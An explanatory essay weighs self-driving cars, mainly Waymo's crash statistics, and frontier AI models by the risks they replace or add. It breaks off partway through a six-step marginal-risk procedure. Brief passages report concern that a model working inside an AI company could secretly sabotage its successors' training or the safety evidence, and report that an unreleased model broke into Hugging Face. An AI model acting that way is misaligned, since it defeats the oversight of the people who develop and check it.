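# Judging self-driving cars and frontier AI models by the dangers they replace or reduce

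## What does it mean to judge a technology by what it replaces?

A self-driving car is a vehicle in which a computer carries out the whole task of driving. These cars crash and sometimes kill people. Engineers and regulators mostly judge them against the human drivers they replace, who also crash and kill people. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time, such as the strongest models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Some researchers fear that more powerful successors could cause a catastrophe. One reply, similar to the case for self-driving cars, is that a world without advanced AI is also dangerous and AI might make it less so. Whether this reply works depends on exactly what AI replaces or prevents.

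### The terms

The baseline is the risk that would exist without the technology. For a driverless taxi, it is the chance of a crash on the same trip with a human driver. Net risk is the risk a technology adds minus the risk it removes, so a drug that kills five patients a year and saves twenty has a net risk of minus fifteen deaths a year.

A technology can reduce risk through substitution, which replaces a dangerous activity, or through protection, which prevents or lessens a danger that arises elsewhere. A household that switches from candles to electric light and has fewer fires as a result has reduced its risk through substitution. A smoke alarm provides protection because it wakes people when something else catches fire, though it replaces nothing.

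Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, for example from a large enough asteroid strike. Some existential risks are state risks, which build up for as long as a dangerous condition lasts. Nuclear war is one, since every further year with nuclear arsenals adds to the total risk. Others are transition risks, which come with a single change, such as the first creation of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in practically every field. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "step risk" for what Toby Ord calls "transition risk" in his book *The Precipice*.

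The difference matters because the size of a state risk depends on the period considered. A hypothetical danger with a constant 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring each year carries a risk of about 1% over a decade and about 9.5% over a century. Taking a one-off 5% risk to end that danger permanently would look reckless to someone planning for ten years but sensible to someone planning for a hundred.

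### The accounting identity

The comparison itself fits on one line. The net change in risk equals the risk added, minus the risk removed by substitution, minus the risk removed by protection:

N = A − S − P

If N is negative, people are safer with the technology than without it. All the terms have to use the same unit, such as deaths per year or the probability of extinction this century, and cover the same period. If a technology reduces a danger that it created, the reduction doesn't count toward P. The danger that remains is part of A.

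The substitution term has some structure of its own, because people rarely use a new technology only where they used the old one. The displacement share, d, is the fraction of a technology's use that replaces the dangerous activity instead of adding new activity. If u is the amount of use, a the harm per unit of use, and b the harm per unit of the old activity, then

A = u × a

S = d × u × b

Leave protection out, and the technology lowers risk only when a/b is smaller than d. So if half of its use is new activity, it has to be more than twice as safe as what it replaces just to break even. (This assumes that one unit of the new replaces one unit of the old, and that the displaced uses are about as dangerous as the average.)

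Drugs have replaced most, but not all, surgery for stomach ulcers. Surgeons used to remove part of the stomach or cut the nerves that stimulate its acid. Then Barry Marshall and Robin Warren discovered that a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, is the main cause of ulcers, and a course of antibiotics became the cure. According to *Five Advances for Benign Foregut Surgery in the Last 50 Years*, a review by surgeons, planned operations for ulcers had died out by the early 1990s. Emergency operations for bleeding ulcers declined more slowly, and surgeons still operate on ulcers that have perforated.

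Now some invented numbers. Suppose 1,000 patients a year have an operation that kills 2 in every 100. A medicine arrives whose side effects kill 1 patient in 1,000. Because a pill is easy to take, doctors prescribe it to 5,000 people, of whom 900 would otherwise have gone to the surgeon and 4,100 would have put up with the pain. Suppose too that the medicine wards off a cancer that the operation did nothing about, and saves 3 of the 5,000 that way. The risk added is 5 deaths, substitution removes 18, and protection removes 3:

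N = 5 − 18 − 3 = −16

Sixteen fewer people die each year. But suppose that only 200 of the 5,000 would otherwise have had the operation. Substitution then prevents 4 deaths instead of 18, and N is only −2. The medicine is still twenty times safer per patient than the operation, but it now causes more deaths than it prevents by replacing operations, and N is negative only because of the cancer benefit. If the study behind that benefit turns out to be wrong, the medicine adds one death a year on balance.

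### Why substitution and protection need different evidence

To estimate S, an analyst needs a measured rate of harm for the old activity and proof that the new technology displaced it. Both are ordinary empirical questions. Operations and car journeys happen in huge numbers, and there are records of the deaths.

Judging a technology by what it replaces is ordinary but not easy, mostly because it is hard to choose the right baseline. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, imagine a new automated car driving on empty city streets in fair weather. Its maker compares it with the average human driver, whose car is twelve years old and whose miles include snow, twilight and some drunk driving. This makes the computer driver look better than a fair comparison would. Koopman and Widen also describe what they call a risk subsidy. Suppose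 a company fits its cars with both a computer driver and automatic emergency braking, and the cars beat the national average. The braking system could account for the whole gain, even if the computer drives worse than a person would in the same car. The computer driver should therefore be compared with a human driving the same car with the same braking system.

The baseline risk is not zero just because the old activity looks harmless. *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (Wiener, 1998) gives the example of workers who remove asbestos from buildings. Some of them get hurt, but only the risk beyond what they would have faced in their other likely jobs should count against the clean-up.

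A claim that a technology protects people is different, because the analyst must estimate the probability of a separate danger, one the technology neither causes nor replaces, and then show that the technology lowers it. This is manageable for smoke alarms, since houses burn often enough to compare homes with and without them. Existential risks have no such record. In *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, Wiener (2020) observes that such events are too rare for regulators to learn from and too devastating to wait for. He considers this the strongest case for precaution, but adds that precautions can carry catastrophic risks of their own, which also have to be weighed.

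So an estimate of P for an existential danger multiplies a judgement of how likely the danger is by a judgement of how much the technology would reduce it. A forecaster who puts some danger at 1% this century, and thinks a technology would halve it, gets half a percentage point of protection. Another who puts the same danger at 0.1%, and expects the technology to cut it by a tenth, gets a figure fifty times smaller. No data comparable to surgical records will settle which estimate is nearer the truth. An estimated P therefore deserves less confidence than a measured S, though this doesn't justify setting P at zero. The same caution applies to A whenever the added risk is itself existential, so anyone sceptical of speculative benefits should also doubt precise estimates of speculative harms.

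### Risk-risk analysis

Calculations of this kind come from the study of regulation. The best-known account is *Risk vs. Risk* by Graham and Wiener (1995), a book of case studies from the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis. They called their method risk tradeoff analysis, but many others call it risk-risk analysis. Rascoff and Revesz (2002), in *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis*, credit Lester Lave with first explaining the idea in 1981.

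The method starts with a target risk, the one a policy aims to reduce, and then identifies the countervailing risks the policy creates. For example, Wiener's 1998 article cites figures from the US road-safety agency showing that passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children since their introduction. Airbags saved far more people than they killed, but the deaths fell on a different group from the people saved. Graham and Wiener called this "risk transfer", meaning that the same type of harm lands on a different population. (They also used "risk substitution" for a new type of harm to the same population, which differs from substitution as defined above.) They wanted analysts to go beyond the net count and look for options that reduce both risks, such as seating children in the back and designing airbags that adjust to the passenger.

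Their work also covers displacement. *What's the Risk in Risk?* (Esty, 1996), a review of the book, summarises Graham's chapter on American fuel-economy rules. Efficient cars cost less to run, so people drive more. The rules also raise the price of new cars relative to old ones, so people keep inefficient old cars longer. Both effects reduce the fuel saving, much as the 4,100 extra patients reduced the gain from the invented medicine.

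Rascoff and Revesz thought the method was lopsided because its practitioners looked for the harmful side effects of regulation and overlooked the helpful ones, or "ancillary benefits." One of their examples is a limit on carbon monoxide in car exhaust, which was meant to make the air cleaner but also reduced deaths from carbon monoxide accidents and suicides. Wiener has since pointed out that the 1995 book did call for considering co-benefits as well as countervailing harms. Whoever is right, the identity above must include both harms and benefits, because P measures ancillary benefits of this kind.

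The complaint matters more for frontier models than for airbags. Regulators require airbags in order to save lives, so anyone judging airbags counts the lives saved first. No company trains a frontier model chiefly to prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. Any protection the model offers is a side benefit, and an analyst who lists only the ways AI could go wrong will miss it. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake of listing the disasters a model might help prevent and leaving out the new dangers it creates.

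### The two arguments in short

Koopman and Widen describe the obvious safety standard for an automated car as "net at least as good as a human driver", which engineers call positive risk balance. In 2017 a German ethics commission held that regulators should not license automated driving without it. Koopman and Widen consider this necessary but not sufficient. They imagine a fleet that halves road deaths but whose only victims are children getting on or off school buses, and they doubt that the public would accept it.

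In its strongest form, the argument for self-driving cars is that people will keep travelling by road whatever regulators decide, and human drivers already kill at a known rate, roughly one death per 74 million miles in the United States. A computer driver that does better on the same roads in the same weather, and that takes over journeys people would have driven anyway, starts preventing deaths as soon as it goes into service. Some of the people it saves are pedestrians who never chose to ride in it. Waiting for a near-perfect machine means keeping the more dangerous driver in the meantime. The argument holds without a protection term, as long as S exceeds A.

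Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes the argument for frontier models about as sharply as anyone has, although most of his paper concerns the life expectancy of people now alive. He likens the choice to risky surgery for a fatal illness. In his brief discussion of catastrophe, he argues that humanity has no "risk-free baseline". It already lives with some existential risk, which accumulates for as long as present conditions last and which Bostrom expects to grow as powerful technologies other than AI arrive. A superintelligence that reliably did what people wanted could help governments avoid wars and counter new bioweapons, and it could keep doing so indefinitely. Creating it would carry a grave transition risk, but humanity would run that risk only once. If that risk is smaller than the accumulated risk it would end, then never building the system is more dangerous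 than building it.

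## How is the net effect of self-driving cars estimated?

Nearly everything known about the safety of driverless cars comes from Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and now runs robotaxis, ride-hailing cars with nobody at the wheel. American regulators require every operator to report its crashes but not its mileage, which is needed to calculate a crash rate. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* notes that Waymo is the only major operator to publish its driverless miles voluntarily. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, describes a 2023 accident in San Francisco in which a car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian 20 feet. GM closed Cruise the following year, and researchers who later reviewed its crash reports lacked the mileage to calculate a crash rate. The estimate below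 is therefore only for Waymo and may not hold for other companies' cars.

### Miles, expected crashes, observed crashes

The estimate takes four steps. Count the miles the driverless cars covered, m. Find the rate b at which human drivers crash on comparable roads, and multiply the two to get E, the number of crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance. Count the crashes the driverless cars actually had, O. Then subtract:

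E = m × b

crashes avoided = E − O

Waymo publishes the figures needed for this estimate on its Safety Impact page. The latest release as of late November 2026 covers 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver through June 2026. Waymo reports 841 fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82.12%. Dividing 841 by 0.8212 gives about 1,024 crashes expected of human drivers, and subtracting 841 leaves about 183 observed with Waymo's cars. The same calculation for crashes that seriously injured or killed someone gives about 58 expected and 3 observed.

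| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Human injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's per million miles | Expected | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 1.95 | 0.56 | 180 | 52 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 6.71 | 0.67 | 553 | 55 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 2.49 | 0.86 | 167 | 58 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.25 | 0.52 | 68 | 11 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 6.44 | 0.81 | 56 | 7 |

The last two columns are Waymo's mileage multiplied by its rounded rates. San Francisco accounts for 30% of the miles but almost 60% of the avoided crashes, because the human rate there is more than three times the rate in Phoenix. Without San Francisco, the reduction falls from 82% to 73%. That is still a large effect, but the drop shows how much the estimate depends on b, which nobody observes directly. Waymo estimates b from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where it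 operates, excluding freeways.

Waymo counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes when estimating the human crash rate, which nearly doubles it. In 2022, American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles of driving, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company's record counts only its own crashed vehicles, which usually hit or were hit by somebody else's car, so the fair comparison is with the 3.3.

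Waymo also raises the human injury rate to account for crashes that are never reported to the police. NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, whereas Waymo must report all of its own. This adjustment is the easiest to dispute, because the 32% is a national figure and Waymo concedes that the true share may vary from place to place. Without the adjustment, the expected number of crashes falls to roughly 700, and Waymo's 183 is still 74% lower.

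Waymo also adjusts the human crash rate for location, giving more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes per mile. It can't yet adjust for time of day, because the official mileage figures are annual averages. People crash more often late at night, so if robotaxis do a disproportionate share of late-night driving, the benchmark understates how often people would crash driving at the same times.

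Koopman and Widen's objection that the average human drives an old car without modern safety equipment applies fully to this benchmark. Waymo responds with a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which the reinsurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo and which Waymo says is still in peer review. The study found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90% fewer than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. This suggests that newer cars explain little of the gap, though Koopman and Widen asked for a comparison with the same car with the same automatic braking, not just a recent car.

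Chance is a minor source of error compared with these problems. If crashes happen independently of one another, a count of 183 is compatible with a true average between about 157 and 212, which puts the reduction between 79% and 85%. A mistake in the benchmark could easily shift the estimate by more than that.

### The insurers' institute repeats the exercise

Waymo's employees designed these methods and published them in peer-reviewed journals, but a sceptic would want an independent estimate. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit that has crash-tested American cars since the 1990s, produced one in July 2026. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) uses the reports that driverless-car companies filed with NHTSA between 2021 and 2024. Those reports include incidents that no human driver would report, such as a car scraping its underside as it turns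 into a parking lot. The researchers therefore read each narrative and coded whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. They coded yes if an airbag had gone off, but judged a crash unlikely to reach the police if somebody complained of pain but left the scene.

IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) classified only 22% of 736 crashes as police-reportable. Waymo accounted for 89 of them, and 64 of those happened with no human driver, over about 50 million miles. The study compared them with the police-reported crashes of human drivers, who drove 222 billion miles in the same places over the same period. Waymo's rate was 68% lower for all police-reportable crashes and 81% lower for crashes with injuries.

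The 68% reduction implies about 200 expected crashes against the 64 observed. Coding the crashes by hand leaves room for judgement, but the coders would have had to miss two out of every three police-reportable crashes to produce the whole gap, which seems unlikely. A more serious concern is that the independent analysis relied on raw data that were only partly independent. Waymo supplied both the mileage and the crash reports, though federal rules require it to file the reports.

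The results vary by city. IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin. The Austin figure is weak evidence because Waymo only began operating there in 2024, and IIHS describes the sample as relatively small. In San Francisco, Waymo's own figures show its largest advantage, with a rate of injury crashes 90% lower than the human rate. The gap between the two San Francisco estimates may be partly because IIHS counted all police-reportable crashes, and partly because Waymo gave extra weight to dense districts. Both estimates show a benefit in that city, but its size is much less certain.

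In both sources, rear-end crashes stand out among those that remain. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected from its benchmark. But it had 88 rear-end crashes with injuries, compared with 169 expected, and these make up nearly half of all its injury crashes. In the study by Teoh and colleagues, Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, but they were hit from behind only 40% less often, since they have limited control over inattentive drivers behind them.

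The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Waymo, now being tested in Philly, has a safer track record* reports that the IIHS researchers acknowledged that Waymo ran no driverless cars on freeways during the study, and that human drivers have 22% of their police-reported crashes there. Henry Liu, an engineer at the University of Michigan whom Zipper interviewed, thinks this makes the comparison unfair. Waymo's own benchmark also excludes freeways, so if the objection concerned only Waymo's 82% figure, I would say the comparison is fair for city streets but the figure shouldn't be applied to driving in general.

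The other limit is that the cars often drive empty, so there are fewer occupants to injure. Koopman told Zipper he would expect a robotaxi to do only a third as much harm to its occupants as an ordinary taxi. He estimated that a robotaxi is empty half the time and carries one person the other half, while a taxi always has a driver and carries a passenger half the time. He is right about occupants, but empty cars can't account for the whole effect. Airbags inflate whether or not anyone is sitting behind them, and Waymo also had 82% fewer crashes with an airbag deployment. Empty seats don't protect pedestrians either, and Waymo's cars had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with the 93 predicted by the benchmark.

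### Why nobody can yet compare deaths

Deaths matter most, but there are too few of them to estimate the effect reliably. Americans drive about 80 million miles per road death according to the figure Zipper uses, or 74 million according to Koopman and Widen. At either rate, only three or four deaths would be expected over Waymo's 271.3 million miles.

Zipper reports that Waymo had been involved in two fatal crashes in roughly its first 127 million miles, without being directly responsible for either. Tucson.com's *Data* (2026), a news report on the Phoenix fleet, describes a fatal crash from September 2025. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and fell into the road, where an oncoming car hit the rider and drove away. Matthew Raifman, a road-safety researcher at Berkeley, used the miles and deaths to calculate a death rate, which was higher than the average American driver's.

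Raifman's division is correct, but two deaths are too few to support much of a conclusion. If deaths occur at random, a fleet exactly as deadly as the average driver would have had two or more by that point about 47% of the time, and a fleet half as deadly about 19% of the time. That many deaths would be surprising, with a chance of about 1 in 30, only if Waymo had reduced deaths as much as it has reduced injury crashes. The comparison also repeats the mismatch between crashes and crashed vehicles, because it counts every fatal crash involving a Waymo car against Waymo, while the national rate counts each death once, however many vehicles were involved. The national rate also includes rural highways, where Waymo's cars had not been driving.

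Waymo accepts that it hasn't driven enough miles to judge its cars on deaths alone, and for now it groups deaths with serious injuries. Koopman thinks a clear comparison would take about 2 billion miles. At the average rate, 25 people would die over that distance, which is enough to tell whether a fleet is much safer. Until then, the claim that robotaxis save lives is an extrapolation, though probably a sound one, from the injuries they avoid.

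### Do the miles replace human driving?

So far the comparison has been between a Waymo mile and a human-driven mile. The 841 avoided crashes are crashes that human drivers would have had if they had driven all 271.3 million miles, but nobody has shown that people would have driven that many miles without Waymo.

The displacement share d is here the fraction of driverless miles that replace human-driven ones. Let r be the risk of a driverless mile as a fraction of the human risk b. Over u driverless miles, with no protection to count, the accounting identity becomes

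N = u × b × (r − d)

so risk falls only when d exceeds r. With 183 crashes observed and 1,024 expected, r is 0.18. More than 18% of Waymo's miles must therefore replace human driving, or the service adds injuries.

The formula is biased against robotaxis because it treats every other kind of travel they displace as harmless. Streetsblog New York City's *Waymo Is Not In The ‘Vision Zero’ Toolbox* (2026) describes public transport as 95% safer than cars. If 30% of driverless miles replaced journeys with 5% of the risk of human driving, the threshold would drop from 18% to 16.5%. It would drop further where robotaxis replace walking and cycling, since traffic injures pedestrians and cyclists.

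Waymo's service breaks even on crashes when 82% of its own miles are extra driving, which in a big city could be a fraction of 1% of all traffic. Waymo regards the problem as remote because it mistakenly argues that overall driving would have to grow by more than 80% before its service caused a net increase in crashes. A small fleet whose passengers would all otherwise have taken the bus would cause more crashes than it prevented while hardly changing the total mileage. At the other extreme, if Waymo's cars replaced every human driver, total driving could grow more than fivefold before the number of crashes returned to its old level.

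Zipper, by contrast, worries that extra driving could outweigh the safety gain. He calculates that if self-driving cars are 20% safer and expand total driving by 30%, crashes rise by 4% (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04). The arithmetic is correct, but the measured safety gain is much larger than 20%. With r at 0.18, 30% more driving would still leave 77% fewer crashes once the switch was complete. *Self-driving vehicles could widen access while adding traffic* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports a review that combined 195 estimates from 26 research articles and found an average increase of 5.95% in vehicle miles. These estimates are projections, not observations of current robotaxis, but if they are anywhere near right, extra driving would not cancel the benefit of replacing most human drivers. The benefit is less certain for today's small fleets, which may attract passengers who weren't driving in the first place.

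Nobody seems to have published a survey that asks robotaxi riders how they would otherwise have travelled. Waymo (2024) told San Francisco's transport authority that 36% of its riders there had used the service to connect to public transport, but this doesn't show how they would have travelled without it. The closest evidence is a University of California, Davis survey of people who use Uber and Lyft, which had human drivers. Streetsblog California's *Half of Uber, Lyft Trips Replace More Sustainable Options* (2024) reports that 47% of those trips replaced public transport, carpooling, walking or cycling, and that almost 6% would not have happened at all. Public transport was the option people most often gave up, according to a passage from the study reprinted by the San Francisco news site 48 Hills. Presumably most of the remaining trips, about 47%, replaced a private car or a taxi.

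The 47% figure is well above the 18% threshold, but it is a share of trips, and robotaxis also drive many miles between trips. Abdelhalim, in *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles*, analysed more than 86 million miles of Waymo's driving in California, and Streetsblog California (2026) reports his finding that roughly 45% of those miles were driven with no passenger aboard. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found from state data that this share rose from 41.1% in the second quarter of 2026 to 47.9% in the third, perhaps because the fleet had grown faster than demand.

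Human ride-hailing drivers also cruise around empty. Fleisher, who manages policy research at Waymo, puts their empty share at roughly 40% in *Waymo Speaks* (2026). The difference between them and robotaxis may be larger in some places. Streetsblog New York City's *Waymo Cars Mean Way Mo' Traffic* (2026) describes a Hunter College report that found 0.71 empty miles for every passenger mile among Waymo's cars in California, against 0.49 for Uber and Lyft in New York. Fleisher objects that New York is much denser, so cars there travel less far to reach the next passenger. She also cites a modelling study that Waymo requested from university researchers, in which letting robotaxis wait at the kerb cut their empty miles by more than 60%.

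These figures are enough for a rough range. Assume that 45% of robotaxi miles and 40% of human ride-hailing miles are empty, that trips are of similar length, and that other ways of travelling carry no risk:

| What the passengers would otherwise have done | Displacement share d | Injury crashes avoided, out of 1,024 expected |
|---|---|---|
| All taken a human-driven Uber or Lyft | 0.92 | about 755 |
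| All driven their own cars | 0.55 | about 380 |
| The mix in the Davis survey, with 47% travelling by car | 0.26 | about 80 |

So the 841 is an upper limit, which applies only if every driverless mile, empty or not, replaced a human-driven one. In the bottom row, the service still does slightly more good than harm, but only a tenth of the headline benefit remains. At the empty share of the third quarter of 2026, the bottom row's d falls to about 0.24. It would reach the break-even point if 62% of the miles were empty.

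The earnings of ride-hailing drivers suggest that the top row is nearest the truth. Tidmarsh (2026), in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers*, reports that drivers in Los Angeles have worked and earned less since Waymo arrived. The data come from Gridwise, which collects information from drivers. Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever* warns that its comparison of cities can't separate the effect of robotaxis from other changes in the market.

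By contrast, YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) used receipts to follow 268 Uber customers who started using Waymo in the second half of 2025. Their total rides, Waymo included, rose by 11% between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Their Uber trips fell by 13.8%, but those of customers who never tried Waymo fell by 13.2%, so Waymo hardly seems to have drawn people away from Uber. Some of the additional rides may have replaced drives in the customers' own cars, which the receipts wouldn't show. The adopters were also few, unusually heavy users, and self-selected. Still, this is the only evidence here that follows individual robotaxi riders, and it is hard to reconcile with the top row.

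Citywide accident totals are too coarse to measure the net effect of robotaxis so far. Streetsblog New York City relies on them, pointing out that San Francisco had 2,896 traffic injuries in 2023 and 2,907 in 2025. (The article calls this a rise of 2.6%, but it is 0.4%.) Waymo had driven about 53.5 million miles in the area by the end of 2025, according to the Tucson.com report. At Waymo's current rates, full substitution over that distance would have avoided about 320 injury crashes over several years, and perhaps a third of those would never have entered police records. An effect of that size could easily go unnoticed in a city with 2,900 recorded injuries a year. The flat totals show that robotaxis have not transformed road safety in San Francisco, but we can't use them to tell whether d is 0.26 or 0.92.

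The net effect depends on how dangerous the displaced driving was, as well as how much of it there was. If Waymo mainly replaces professional drivers who crash half as often as the average motorist, then r, the ratio of Waymo's crash rate to that of the drivers it replaces, doubles from 0.18 to 0.36. If it takes home people who would have driven drunk, r is lower than 0.18. Waymo says there are no public data for calculating a separate crash rate for taxi or ride-hailing drivers.

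### Failures that hit the whole fleet

The narrow range given earlier for Waymo's injury reduction, 79% to 85%, was calculated on the assumption that crashes are independent. For human drivers this is nearly true, since one person's drinking or bad eyesight has no effect on a stranger's driving across town. Robotaxis share their software, so a single fault can affect thousands of cars on the same day.

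Milder versions of this have already happened. When a power cut darkened San Francisco's traffic lights on 20 December 2025, many Waymos stopped where they were and jammed major intersections. Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, has suggested that the company's remote staff, who help cars that get confused, may have contributed to the problem. Hubbard counts 4.9 such interventions per 1,000 miles in California. A support centre staffed for that rate could not cope if most of the fleet needed help at once. A blocked intersection can also cause harm that crash counts don't include, for instance by delaying an ambulance.

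In the same month Waymo issued a recall because its cars had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses. Cummings suspected a flawed software update, and the company declined to address that possibility directly. In May 2026 Waymo took its cars off freeways in several cities because of problems around construction sites, and it began to return them at the end of July. These last two cases also show an advantage of shared software over human drivers, since a company can correct or withdraw all its cars at once.

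A rare and severe fault is much harder to see in an average. Suppose a hypothetical fault has a 1% chance of occurring in any year and would cause 2,000 injury crashes before anyone stopped the fleet. It adds 20 crashes a year to the expected total, but there is a 90% chance that ten years of records would show no sign of it. More mileage under the same software doesn't help much, because new versions and unfamiliar events like the power cut are the tests for this sort of fault. After 50 updates without a disaster, the risk at each update could still be nearly 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

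Koopman suggested to Zipper that companies "reset the odometer" after a major update and start counting miles again. That would guard against crediting new software with the old version's record, but it would leave every version with too few miles to judge. Trent Victor, Waymo's director of safety research, replied that each major update goes through simulation, real-world testing and a readiness review. For faults that could affect the whole fleet at once, the quality of those checks is better evidence than the number of miles driven.

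## What does a frontier model replace?

A robotaxi only drives, and police records show how often human drivers crash. Most of the thousands of jobs that a frontier model does have no record of catastrophes. Substitution can only remove risk that the old activity carried, so if a model takes over work that never threatened many lives, S in the accounting identity stays close to zero, however well the model does the work.

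The table covers six kinds of work that models do or might do. The middle column is a matter of judgement, because there is no equivalent of crash statistics for advice or computer code. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, watch for most of the hazards in the right column under their own safety policies.

| Work the model replaces | How likely that work was to cause a catastrophe | Catastrophic hazard the model adds |
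|---|---|---|
| Web search | Hardly at all | Step-by-step help for a novice trying to make a weapon |
| Expert advice | Hardly at all, since few experts would help a terrorist | Rare weapons expertise for anyone who gets past the safeguards |
| Programming | Low for most code, higher where millions of machines depend on it | Hidden sabotage, including of later AI systems |
| Scientific work | Low in most fields, serious in laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens | New weapons, and AI research too fast for people to oversee |
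| Security testing | Low, since testers work with permission | Automated attacks on a scale human hackers could not manage |
| Human decisions in crises | High, since leaders can start a nuclear war by mistake | Faster escalation, and the same error on several sides at once |

Web search is the clearest example. When someone asks a model how vaccines work instead of searching the web, the model replaces an activity that did not kill people.

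Self-driving cars can reduce deaths if they crash less often than the human drivers they replace. Experts on biological weapons don't cause a regular toll of deaths that a model could reduce, and replacing them removes an obstacle to making the weapons. Designing a new biological weapon takes rare knowledge, and its rarity protects everyone. One danger threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a model that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" behind new chemical and biological weapons. With such a model, a well-funded team would no longer have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

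The companies treat success at research in the same way. Anthropic would consider its threshold for automated research crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a lower threshold, which a model would reach if it were as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Both companies treat reaching these thresholds as a warning, whereas a carmaker would celebrate a computer that could do everything a driver does.

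Using models for programming adds a hazard because AI companies use their own models to build the next ones. Anthropic worries that a model with wide access inside such a company could tamper with the training of its successors, or with the evidence people use to judge whether they are safe. A human programmer could do that too, but copies of a single model might all share one hidden motive, which a company's programmers don't.

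When a frontier model does security testing, it replaces a low-risk activity in which people break into their clients' systems and report the holes. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the most dangerous level of cyber capability that the company tracks. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) warned that such models can strengthen defences but also enable attacks at unprecedented speed and scale. Another unreleased OpenAI model has already broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

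Most of the work that models take over carried little catastrophic risk, so there is little to subtract from any catastrophic risk the models add. Patients do die because doctors misdiagnose them, and a better adviser would save some of these patients, but such deaths happen one at a time. Whether they should be counted together with a risk of extinction is a separate question.

### When the replaced work was dangerous

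A good reply to this is that people also make catastrophic mistakes. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, reportedly because workers had removed a filter and nobody put it back. That same year, American warning screens falsely showed a massive Soviet missile attack after training data got into the live system. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world.

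The reply shows a problem with generalizing about "most" displaced work. Nearly all of the risk may come from a tiny fraction of that work, so an average over everything people use models for would be misleading. A model's effect on risk depends mainly on how much of the dangerous work it takes over and how much better it does that work than whatever it replaces.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that laboratory accidents have a 0.2% chance of starting a pandemic in any year. Models take over a tenth of the risky handling and cause half as many accidents as people do. The yearly risk then falls by

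0.2% × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.01 percentage points

If the same models raise the yearly chance of a deliberate pandemic by more than they lower the chance of an accidental one, substitution in laboratories does not offset the added risk. The reduction in this example is small, even though the accidental risk is not, because the models are used for only part of the laboratory work and improve only some of that part.

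The share is probably low for the models people use now. A chatbot can draft a laboratory protocol, but a person still has to carry it out, and in Sverdlovsk somebody needed to refit a piece of hardware. The share could rise if robots do this physical work.

Software is a better candidate, because models replace much human programming. But they also increase the amount of code, so the displacement problem arises again. If a model makes half as many dangerous mistakes per line as human programmers, and people use it to produce three times as many lines, the number of dangerous mistakes rises by half.

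Military command is the hardest case to dismiss, since a single bad decision could kill tens of millions of people and even a small improvement would matter a lot. But the history doesn't clearly favour machines. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. A model might well do better than a frightened general, but there have been too few nuclear crises to compare the two the way researchers compare self-driving cars with human drivers. If a model only advises, it replaces staff officers, and the commander still makes the decision.

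So S is above zero in a few places, and a defender of frontier models would have to estimate it there. Pointing out that humans make mistakes is not enough, because models mostly haven't taken over the work in which human mistakes could be catastrophic.

### Marginal risk

People who study the misuse of AI ask about marginal risk, the extra risk from a model compared with what people can already do with other tools or other models. They rarely talk about substitution, but the two ideas are closely related. A criminal who uses a model in place of a search engine has replaced one dangerous activity with another, so the marginal risk is the total risk he poses with the model minus the risk he would have posed anyway.

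Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this into a procedure. They wrote it for open models, whose weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone can download, but most of it applies to any model. An analyst takes one kind of misuse at a time and goes through six steps:

1. Describe the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
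2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Establish what defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that the models add to the risk, given steps 2 and 3.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

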